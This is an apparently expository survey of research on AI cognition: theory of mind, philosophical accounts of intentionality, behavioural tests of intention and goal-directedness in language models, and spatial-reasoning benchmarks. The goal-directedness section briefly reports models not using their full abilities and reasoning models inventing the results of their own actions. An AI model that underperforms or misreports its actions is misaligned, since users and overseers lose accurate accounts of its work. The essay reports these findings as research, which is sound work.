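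They also calculated how the heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model read about Alice. This changed its answers about her belief slightly more than the equivalent difference from belief stories did. The difference from code had 75% of the effect. But the overlap is incomplete, because the difference from code had only 23% as much effect on photograph questions as the difference from photographs did.

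Researchers have debated a similar question about people for decades. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik reported that preschoolers struggle with "false" photographs as well as false beliefs, which suggests that part of their difficulty is with any representation that conflicts with reality. But brain imaging shows that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs, and many researchers take this as evidence of specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Others have asked whether the comparison tests theory of mind or only working memory.

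Relying on general machinery does not by itself rule out theory of mind. People use general abilities such as memory and attention to work out what others think, and we still credit them with theory of mind. Under Riemer and colleagues' definition, the machinery is irrelevant as long as the system adapts well to others. It would matter to Muchovej and colleagues, whose definition requires a causal model, but the parts of that model need not be used only for minds.

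The finding does weaken the false-belief task as evidence, because detecting an outdated record is only a small part of understanding a mind. A photograph can be out of date too, but it has no desires and doesn't act on what it shows. A system could detect the mismatch between Alice's belief and reality without being able to work out what she will do if she is also hungry, in a hurry or trying to avoid the owner. Whether the system's internal signal is about Alice's belief at all is a further, philosophical question.

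The experiments also don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, with two possible answers and no beliefs about beliefs, and repeated only some of the analyses in a second model. They also discuss work by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, who found a signal in language models that depends on whether one character can see what another is doing. Tracking what a character can see is closer to reasoning about minds than anything the photograph task requires. A story in which Alice and Bob hold different outdated beliefs would be a harder test, because the model would have to track whose belief was whose as well as detect that both were wrong.

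## Intentionality as meaning something and as acting on purpose

Sahin and colleagues found a signal in a language model that changes when Alice's belief goes out of date. Calling it a signal about her belief assumes that something inside a model can have intentionality, which means being about something. A thing can have intentionality without having intentions. For example, a map of Paris is about Paris but doesn't act on purpose.

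It is less clear that a thing can have intentions without intentionality, because an intention is about the outcome the agent is aiming for. Beliefs and desires are about things too, which is why some researchers call nested mental states "orders of intentionality". But a test of intention measures only what a system does, such as whether it stops reaching for a lift button once the lift is on its way. A system could pass without any internal state that is about the lift.

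Evidence that a system means something does not show that it acts on purpose. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that a language model's words have meaning because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, even if this is right, it does not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. A score for one sense of "intentionality" therefore does not measure the other. The OECD's creativity scale, for example, uses the word for setting one's own goals, so a system could reach the top of the scale without showing whether any of its internal states are about anything.

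### Brentano's thesis and the Chinese room

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano proposed that intentionality separates the mental from the physical. He held that every mental state is directed at an object and that nothing physical is. A hope, for example, is a hope for something. The object need not exist, since a child can look forward to a visit from Father Christmas, whereas a physical thing such as a snowball can hit only objects that exist.

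One objection is that some mental states, such as a vague gloom, do not seem to be about anything. Another is that words and maps are physical and yet are about things. The usual answer to the second is that words and maps get their aboutness from the people who use them. Philosophers call this "derived" intentionality and the kind that minds have "original" intentionality. A language model's output clearly has the derived kind, because people read and understand it. The dispute is about whether it also has any of the original kind. If Brentano was right, a machine with original intentionality would have a mind.

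John Searle argued in 1980 that no computer could mean or understand anything just by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside take for a native speaker's answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

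According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply argue that the memorised rules might produce an understanding of Chinese that the man cannot report in English, just as his brain does many other things he knows nothing about.

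The "robot reply" is to put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols to the man, who would move the arms without knowing it. He also thought that anyone who makes this reply concedes the main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough.

Searle stipulated that the room's answers are perfect, so no test score could count for or against understanding. He thought that brains produce intentionality through their biology and that a machine would need equivalent causal powers, but he offered no test for those powers. His argument depends heavily on an intuition about the man in the room, and people may have poor intuitions about a program so large that the man could not finish one answer in his lifetime.

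### Predicting behaviour and grounding symbols

Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour could settle whether a system has beliefs and desires. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock. An observer taking the intentional stance assumes that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, as people do when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

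On this view, the question is empirical and the answer can be no. In Riemer and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games, LLaMA-2 70B made accurate predictions but did about as well as a random player. Anyone who thought it believed those predictions and wanted to win would have expected it to win almost every round.

Critics object that Dennett's standard is too easy to meet. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed it was colder. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case, though the design stance predicts its behavior just as well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from his criterion, that its being useful to treat an AI system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. What researchers find inside the system could still outweigh that evidence.

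In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret them, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters would lead the learner only to other strings, never to the things they stand for.

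*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) conflates two thought experiments by giving the man in Searle's Chinese room the dictionary from Harnad's. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Searle asked whether a machine understands, while Harnad asked whether its symbols have meaning and thought his problem could be solved.

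Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A system that can recognize horses and stripes by sight can then learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he calls the first kind of connection direct grounding and the second indirect grounding. Harnad also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. The first requires only conversation, while the second also requires the machine to deal with physical things as a person does, and this ability grounds its words.

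Sensory contact probably cannot explain all aboutness, because thoughts and words can also be about things a camera cannot record, such as Father Christmas or justice. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) notes that Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerns reference to physical things, which is narrower than aboutness in general.

### Whether a language model's words refer

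A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position as the learner with the dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. The octopus knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough that it can cut the cable and answer one castaway in place of the other. It has never come across a coconut on land, so its messages about coconuts do not seem to mean anything to it.

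Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly. That prediction has held up badly, but a plausible answer does not show that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts when a model uses it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may refer to things in the world because of where its training text came from. In their example, ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence as a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's message is a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants' trail is not about anyone.

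Luke has never met Peano. All he knows about him comes from one mistaken sentence, and his only substantial belief about him is actually true of Gödel. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he learned it from a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If they call an elm a beech, they say something false, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches.

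A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read has picked up the name "Peano" from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's isolation from the world does not in itself prevent it from referring to Peano. In support, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a screen of text. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy could refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human being with a mind, so his case does not show that a language model meets whatever other conditions reference requires.

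One such condition might be an intention to use the name as other speakers do. Mandelkern and Linzen think that at most a slight, implicit intention is necessary, of the sort a small child has, and they leave open whether models can have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that this general intention is not always enough, because speakers often need a more specific one to settle what they mean. For example, a basketball player and a computer scientist are both named Michael Jordan. The community's use of the name goes back to both men, so something about the speaker or the conversation has to determine which one is meant.

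*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a related worry, that a model without intentions to communicate could not produce sentences with one definite meaning. Researchers could test part of this by checking whether a model's internal state differs reliably depending on which Jordan the conversation is about, and whether its later sentences depend on that difference. If so, something in the model would serve the same function as a person's intention, though whether it counts as an intention would still be in dispute.

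If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, no test of a model's answers can establish that its words refer to anything. Two models that were exactly alike would answer every question in the same way, even if one had learned from human writing and the other from identical text that monkeys had produced by chance. But only the first model's use of the name "Peano" would have a history that leads back to Peano.

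Coelho Mollo and Millière look inside the model for its connection to the world. They draw two requirements from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Second, evolution or learning must have selected the state for carrying that information, since the first requirement alone leaves no room for error. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to respond to edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, that is an error because the cell has failed to do what it evolved to do.

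Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models meet both requirements, especially those trained with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. If the raters prefer true answers about Paris, the training may select internal states that carry accurate information about Paris. The model does not need a camera for this, and having one would not be enough. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would link the word "football" to sights and movements, but these links would only connect some of its internal states to others.

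Raters reward answers that seem true to them, so one could equally say that training selects for information about raters' opinions rather than about the facts. Questions that most raters get wrong would help to separate these two possibilities. If the model had an internal state that followed the facts on those questions and influenced its answers, that would be some evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view.

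Other critics object to the argument as a whole. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that a link to things in the world is the only kind of grounding relevant to the problem, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might be just as successful without such a link, in which case their success would not be evidence that they have one.

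Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that meaning depends on reference in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and point out that people can think about things that do not exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that many networks of concepts could be internally consistent, so something outside the network must explain why ours fits our world.

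These positions call for different evidence:

| Source of aboutness | What would support it in a language model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The causal powers of brains (Searle) | Physical processes with the same powers, for which there is no agreed test | Showing that the model does nothing but run a program |
| Success of the intentional stance (Dennett) | Beliefs and desires predict new behaviour better than simpler explanations do | The predictions fail, as they did for LLaMA-2 |
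| Contact through senses and movement (Harnad) | The model controls a robot that can recognise and handle what it talks about | It talks fluently about things it cannot recognise |
| Membership of a speech community | Its words have the right history, and it adjusts its usage to that of other speakers | A good argument that membership requires an intention it lacks |
| Selection for carrying information | Training strengthened internal states because they tracked facts | The states track only wording or raters' opinions |
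| Role among other concepts | Its concepts are related to one another much as people's are | The relations fall apart when the wording changes |

Some of this evidence comes from an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours. GPT-3 could then give good codes for other colour words, apparently because it had learned from text how colours are related. This supports the view in the last row, but the experimenters had to supply the first few codes, so the experiment does not show what connected the words to colours before that.

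More experiments of this kind would not settle the dispute, because the philosophers disagree about which facts matter. Anyone scoring intentionality in this sense would first have to adopt one of the theories in the table.

### A test for acting on purpose

Acting on purpose is easier to test than meaning something. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were certain to bring about the same outcome. The agent would then no longer have a reason to choose the original action.

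Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to the fifth floor. It gains 10 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 point for the battery power it uses to press the lift button. The lift will not come unless the robot presses the button. Pressing it also makes the button light up and sounds a chime that wakes a dog. The robot gets 10 − 1 = 9 points if it presses the button and 0 if it does not. The table shows what happens if someone guarantees one of the outcomes in advance.

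| Guaranteed without pressing | Points for not pressing | Is pressing (9 points) still better? | Did the robot intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift comes | 10 | No | Yes |
| The parcel reaches the fifth floor | 10 | No | Yes |
| The button lights up | 0 | Yes | No |
| The dog wakes up | 0 | Yes | No |

The robot intends both its final goal and the step that leads to it. It does not intend to wake the dog, even if it knows it will do so. Lawyers sometimes treat a nearly certain side effect as "indirectly" intended, but Ward and colleagues leave that sense out.

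An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough to explain the action. Suppose the lift is worth only 2 points, and the lit button is worth another 2 because it signals a colleague to wait. The robot still loses 1 point for pressing, so it gets 3 in total. If someone guarantees only the lift, or only the light, the robot gets 2 points for not pressing, so pressing is still better. If someone guarantees both, it gets 4 points for not pressing and has no reason to press. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. Here, that set contains the lift and the light but not the dog.

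Their formal version uses a diagram of what the agent can decide, what its decision affects and what the agent values. The central condition is:

expected value of the chosen policy ≤ expected value of an alternative policy, with the intended outcomes fixed as the chosen policy would have produced them

For the first robot, this inequality is 9 ≤ 10. The formal version also applies to particular circumstances. When a neighbour happens to send the lift down anyway, the robot does not intentionally cause it to arrive.

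In this version, intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

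Researchers usually can't see an AI system's beliefs or values, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If the robot stops reaching for the button once someone else has called the lift, it intended the lift to come. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always responds optimally to changes and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

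Real systems rarely meet these conditions. A robot that presses the button anyway may not have noticed that the lift is coming. A thermostat, by contrast, stops heating when the sun warms the room, so it would seem to intend the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version can apply to a very broad range of systems, but consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

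They applied it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of the trained agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get them.

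Researchers also tested GPT-4 for intention. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change in advice shows that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another test, GPT-4 had to make the user say "banana". It kept trying when the user said "apple", but stopped once the user had said "banana".

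These demonstrations used single conversations, and one shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The test works only if the intervention changes the outcome without changing the system's beliefs or goals. This is hard to ensure for a language model, because any change to its situation also changes its prompt.

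### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The test for intention gives a yes or no for each outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure instead how far a goal helps to predict what a system does, which turns Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They compare two predictions of each action, one that assumes the system is pursuing the goal with some level of competence and one that assumes it chooses at random:

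goal-directedness = average of log(probability given the goal) − log(probability if random)

The level of competence is the one that best fits the behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is an 80% chance of going that way. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random choice it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

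A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures only that its behaviour depends on the cheese. The score also depends on which possible goal the researchers choose. Any system that behaves predictably would get the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative. Their experiments used a small simulated grid, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical for larger problems.

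A further problem is that an agent may fail because it lacks ability, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's results with what it could have achieved by using all the ability it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

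In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A single measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine is typically off by about 0.3 cm. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17.5 cm, and the model actually achieves 17 cm. Its score is then 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. (These heights are invented.)

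To estimate a model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to work out the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it estimated every block that well. Three other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disruptions and distracting text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

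Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something general about each model.

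Everitt and colleagues tested whether long conversations explained the shortfall by taking the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability.

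The results need not mean that the models lacked motivation. Developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that pursues those goals will take fewer measurements, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt. The scores are also a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their own actions.

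In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, navigate mazes drawn in text. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

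The model also moved towards things that only looked like goals. It always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The test for intention could be applied here by starting the model with the key in hand. If it still took the same detours, getting the key would not have been the reason for them.

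The researchers then trained a small network to infer, from the model's internal activity, what the model represented in each square of the maze. The maps were blurred, but they usually placed the goal near its true position. About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if its map had been accurate. These moves look like the sensible actions of an agent with false beliefs.

Some of this agreement must be chance, since there were only four possible moves and more than one could be right. The experiments also do not establish that the model used the maps. Its moves did not change when the researchers altered its activity in one layer, at the places where they had read the maps. Its moves changed only when they altered activity across all layers at certain other points in the text.

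### When behaviour fits several goals

All these methods start with a possible goal, and the same behaviour usually fits more than one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) note that the mouse in the maze might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is a second mouse, moving away from the cheese could be a bluff. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

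A score does depend on the list of possible goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in their grid, the agent always went to the nearest part of it, so a narrower goal than the one they had set explained its behaviour better. But some descriptions are still better than others. "Get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" fitted the CoinRun agent equally well until researchers moved the coin, and then only the second did. If two possible goals predict different behaviour in some situation, researchers can separate them by creating that situation. If the goals always predict the same behaviour, it is hard to see any practical difference between them.

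Language models raise a further problem because the prompt may supply the goal. GPT-4 tried to make the user say "banana" only because it was instructed to. An employee also takes on goals from a manager, but has other aims that last from one task to the next and may lead them to refuse. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes intentions to communicate as fairly stable over time and consistent with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. To find anything similar in a language model, researchers would have to look for goals that persist when the prompt changes or that conflict with it. The pull of the useless key is a small example of behavior that was not in the instructions, though it looks more like a habit than an aim.

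One reply to these doubts is that people's intentions are invisible too. Social psychologists have long studied how people infer the intentions behind one another's behaviour, and *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that have to interpret other agents. People assume that a woman running after a bus wants to catch it, even though her behaviour also fits other goals. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly warn against setting a higher standard for language models than for children.

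This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that behaviour can never be evidence of intention, but it does not show that the same amount of behaviour is enough evidence for a machine. An observer who sees the woman run already knows a lot about people, such as that they get tired, dislike being late and rarely run for no reason. The woman can also explain why she is running, and her explanation is useful evidence because it usually fits what she does next. A language model has learned from many human explanations, so it could give a convincing one even if that explanation had nothing to do with its behaviour. Before treating a model's explanations as evidence, researchers would need to check that its stated aims predict what it does in new situations, including ones where the prompt encourages it to act against those aims.

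## Perceiving and reasoning about space

Spatial perception means working out where things are, how they are oriented and how they would look from another position. It has at least five parts: locating objects, judging distance and size, mentally rotating an object, taking another viewpoint, and building a map of a place by moving through it. In late 2026 the strongest models match people on some of these and are well behind on others. Using sight to guide a movement is a separate ability, as the patient D.F. showed by posting a card through a slot whose angle she could not report.

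### One room in two sets of coordinates

Suppose a living room is 4 m square, and we measure positions in metres east and north from its south-west corner. The door is at (2, 0), the sofa at (2, 4), a bookcase at (0, 2), a green chair at (1, 2) and a red chair at (3, 2). These world-centred (or "allocentric") coordinates stay the same wherever anyone stands. Viewer-centred (or "egocentric") coordinates describe how far ahead and how far to one side a thing is, so they change whenever the viewer moves or turns.

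| Viewer | Green chair | Red chair |
|---|---|---|
| At the door, facing north | 2 m ahead, 1 m to the left | 2 m ahead, 1 m to the right |
| On the sofa, facing south | 2 m ahead, 1 m to the right | 2 m ahead, 1 m to the left |
| At the bookcase, facing east | 1 m straight ahead | 3 m straight ahead |

To convert from world-centred to viewer-centred coordinates, subtract the viewer's position (a, b) from the object's position (x, y), then allow for the viewer's heading h, measured clockwise from north:

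ahead = (x − a) sin h + (y − b) cos h

right = (x − a) cos h − (y − b) sin h

From the sofa, h is 180°, so the green chair is (1 − 2) × (−1) = 1 m to the right. A photograph taken from the door shows the chair on the left. A system that reads "left" from the photograph will therefore pick the wrong chair when asked which one is to the left of a person on the sofa.

People seem to use different abilities to imagine turning an object and to imagine walking around it, even though both can produce the same view. *11Plus-Bench* (2025) cites research by Hegarty and Waller that found a double dissociation between mental rotation and taking another viewpoint. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) describes a classic experiment on mental rotation, in which Shepard and Metzler asked people to decide whether two shapes were the same. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the shapes,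 as if they were turning one of them in their heads at a steady speed.

### Tests from animal and human research

In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Apple turned 15 established tests into a benchmark called SPACE. Five tests concern whole environments. A model sees a walk through a building, then has to judge directions and distances between landmarks, choose the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. Psychologists have used shortcuts since the 1940s to test whether rats form mental maps, because an animal that has only memorised a route can't find a new one. The other ten concern objects and small layouts, and include mental rotation.

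Most tests have an image version and a text version, which uses a grid of characters to show where things are. Comparing the two helps to separate trouble with seeing from trouble with reasoning. This comparison doesn't work for every test, because the text version of mental rotation uses only flat shapes and a few fixed rotations, which makes it much easier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, on four tests whose versions match closely. Guessing would give 25%.

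| Test | Claude, images | Claude, text | People, images | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another viewpoint | 21.8 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Recalling the order of tapped blocks | 56.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adding two grids of dots | 48.0 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Finding targets among distractors | 90.5 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |

With text, Claude could hold positions in memory nearly as well as people, so most of its trouble with the block and dot tests came from the images. It struggled to take another viewpoint in both the text and image versions. All the models also did badly on the large environments. From first-person images, GPT-4o judged directions correctly 32% of the time, compared with 83% for people.

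Ramakrishnan and colleagues titled their paper "Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?" and answered "Not yet." That was a fair summary of 2024 models, but researchers have mostly tested the much stronger 2026 models on benchmarks other than theirs.

### Questions about videos of rooms

The most widely used of these is VSI-Bench. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced it with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, such as homes, offices and factories. Four of its eight tasks are about layout: counting objects, finding the nearest one, judging directions and filling in the turns of a route. Three require estimates of an object's size, a room's area or the distance between two objects. The last is about the order in which objects appear.

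An estimate in metres will almost never be exactly right, so Yang and colleagues give partial credit. They first calculate the relative error:

relative error = |estimate − true value| / true value

The score is the share of ten limits (50%, 45%, 40% and so on down to 5%) that the relative error is below. Suppose two objects are 4.0 m apart and a model estimates 3.3 m. The relative error is 0.7 / 4.0 = 17.5%. This is below the seven limits from 50% to 20% but above 15%, 10% and 5%, so the score is 0.7.

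Because the error is measured relative to the true distance, an estimate that is off by 0.7 m would score 0 if the true distance were 1 m and 0.9 if it were 10 m. A benchmark with many short distances is therefore harder than one with many long ones.

People scored 79% on a sample of 400 questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 33 points lower. People got between 94% and 100% on the layout and order tasks. To average 79% overall, they must have scored only about 50% on the three estimation tasks, so a model could match people at estimation without being very accurate.

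Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini to explain its reasoning and examined 163 of its wrong answers. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning, and far fewer to misreading the video or the question. In one question, a person walked from the door to the bed and then had to turn to face the window. The correct turn was left, but Gemini concluded that the person should turn right because the camera had panned right from the bed to the window. It had answered from the camera's position instead of the person's.

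### Answering without watching

A model can score well on VSI-Bench without using the video, because rooms and furniture tend to have typical sizes. For example, a model that answered "20 square metres" to every question about room size would score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 on hypothetical rooms of 18, 24 and 30 square metres, an average of 0.63. On the benchmark's real questions, always giving the most common answer scores 33% for room size and 62% for counting, where more than half of the correct answers are "2".

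Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could learn from such patterns. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of the VSI-Bench questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every question. Its score rose from 25% to 43% without seeing any video. This tests the benchmark rather than the model, because a model under evaluation would not normally see the other answers. But ordinary training data can have the same patterns. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 similar questions about other rooms, its score rose by 20 points with the video and by 19 points without it.

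To correct for this, they removed 54% of the questions, such as those about objects close to the average size for their type. The trained model's score then fell from 45% to 32% without video, but only from 57% to 49% with it. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap, so the removed questions were the ones that depended least on the video. The filtering also changed the mix of questions, so Brown and colleagues do not offer the shorter version as a direct replacement.

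*ReVSI* (2026) makes a more thorough correction. It reports that many of the original answers were wrong, partly because they came from faulty 3D scans in which some doors had impossible heights. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of a video, so the object in the question may not appear in any of them. *ReVSI* remeasures the objects and rooms by hand, writes new questions for each number of frames, adds objects of unusual size and makes "2" a less common answer. Always giving the most common answer now scores 21% for room size, down from 33%.

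On distance questions, however, the same strategy scores 40% on ReVSI, up from 32% on VSI-Bench. GPT-5.2 scored 41.5% on these questions, which is weak evidence that it can judge distance at all.

The researchers also replaced whole videos with black frames and asked for the size of an object. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, still scored 49%, compared with 70% on the real videos. Another, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored about the same on the real videos, at 69%, but almost nothing on the black ones. Much of InternVL's 70% could therefore have come from knowing how big things usually are.

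Newer benchmarks can have shortcuts of their own. VSI-Super, a set of tests for much longer videos, includes one in which a model must count objects across many rooms. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) points out that these videos never return to a room, so a system can add up the objects room by room without recognising a place it has seen before. A simple check is to play the same video several times in a row. The number of distinct objects stays the same, so a system that recognises the rooms should not change its answer.

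### What the strongest models now match

GPT-5 earned no points for visual reasoning in the 2025 profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 was good at estimating measurements and judging simple relations within one view, but often scored more than 30 percentage points below people at imagining a scene from another viewpoint.

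GPT-6 Astra is considerably better. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared it with five other leading models in September 2026:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Next best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Reasoning about 3D scenes and several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Locating a described object in 3D | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 |

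On these tests, GPT-6 Astra has matched people at 2D spatial reasoning and nearly matched them at combining views, but it is still far behind them at locating objects precisely in 3D space. It is also less precise than specialised programs, with errors 2.3 times as large as a dedicated model's when reconstructing a scene from several images. The human figures come from the papers that introduced each benchmark, so the people and the models may not have been tested under the same conditions, and a difference of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful.

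On average, models also estimate sizes and distances about as well as people, at least on VSI-Bench. *Space-X* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged 51% on the three estimation tasks, about the same as people. It scored 73% on the size of objects, which a model can often guess from the type of object, but only 30% on the distance between two objects, which it can't guess that way. The model may therefore match people's average more because of its general knowledge than because of its perception.

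Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53% on VSI-Bench overall. A harness that selected parts of the video and kept a record of the objects in them raised this to 66%, still 13 points below the human average. The harness raised the model's route-planning score from 53% to 88%, but its distance score only to 40%. Better record-keeping evidently helps a model put turns and landmarks in order, but helps much less with measurement.

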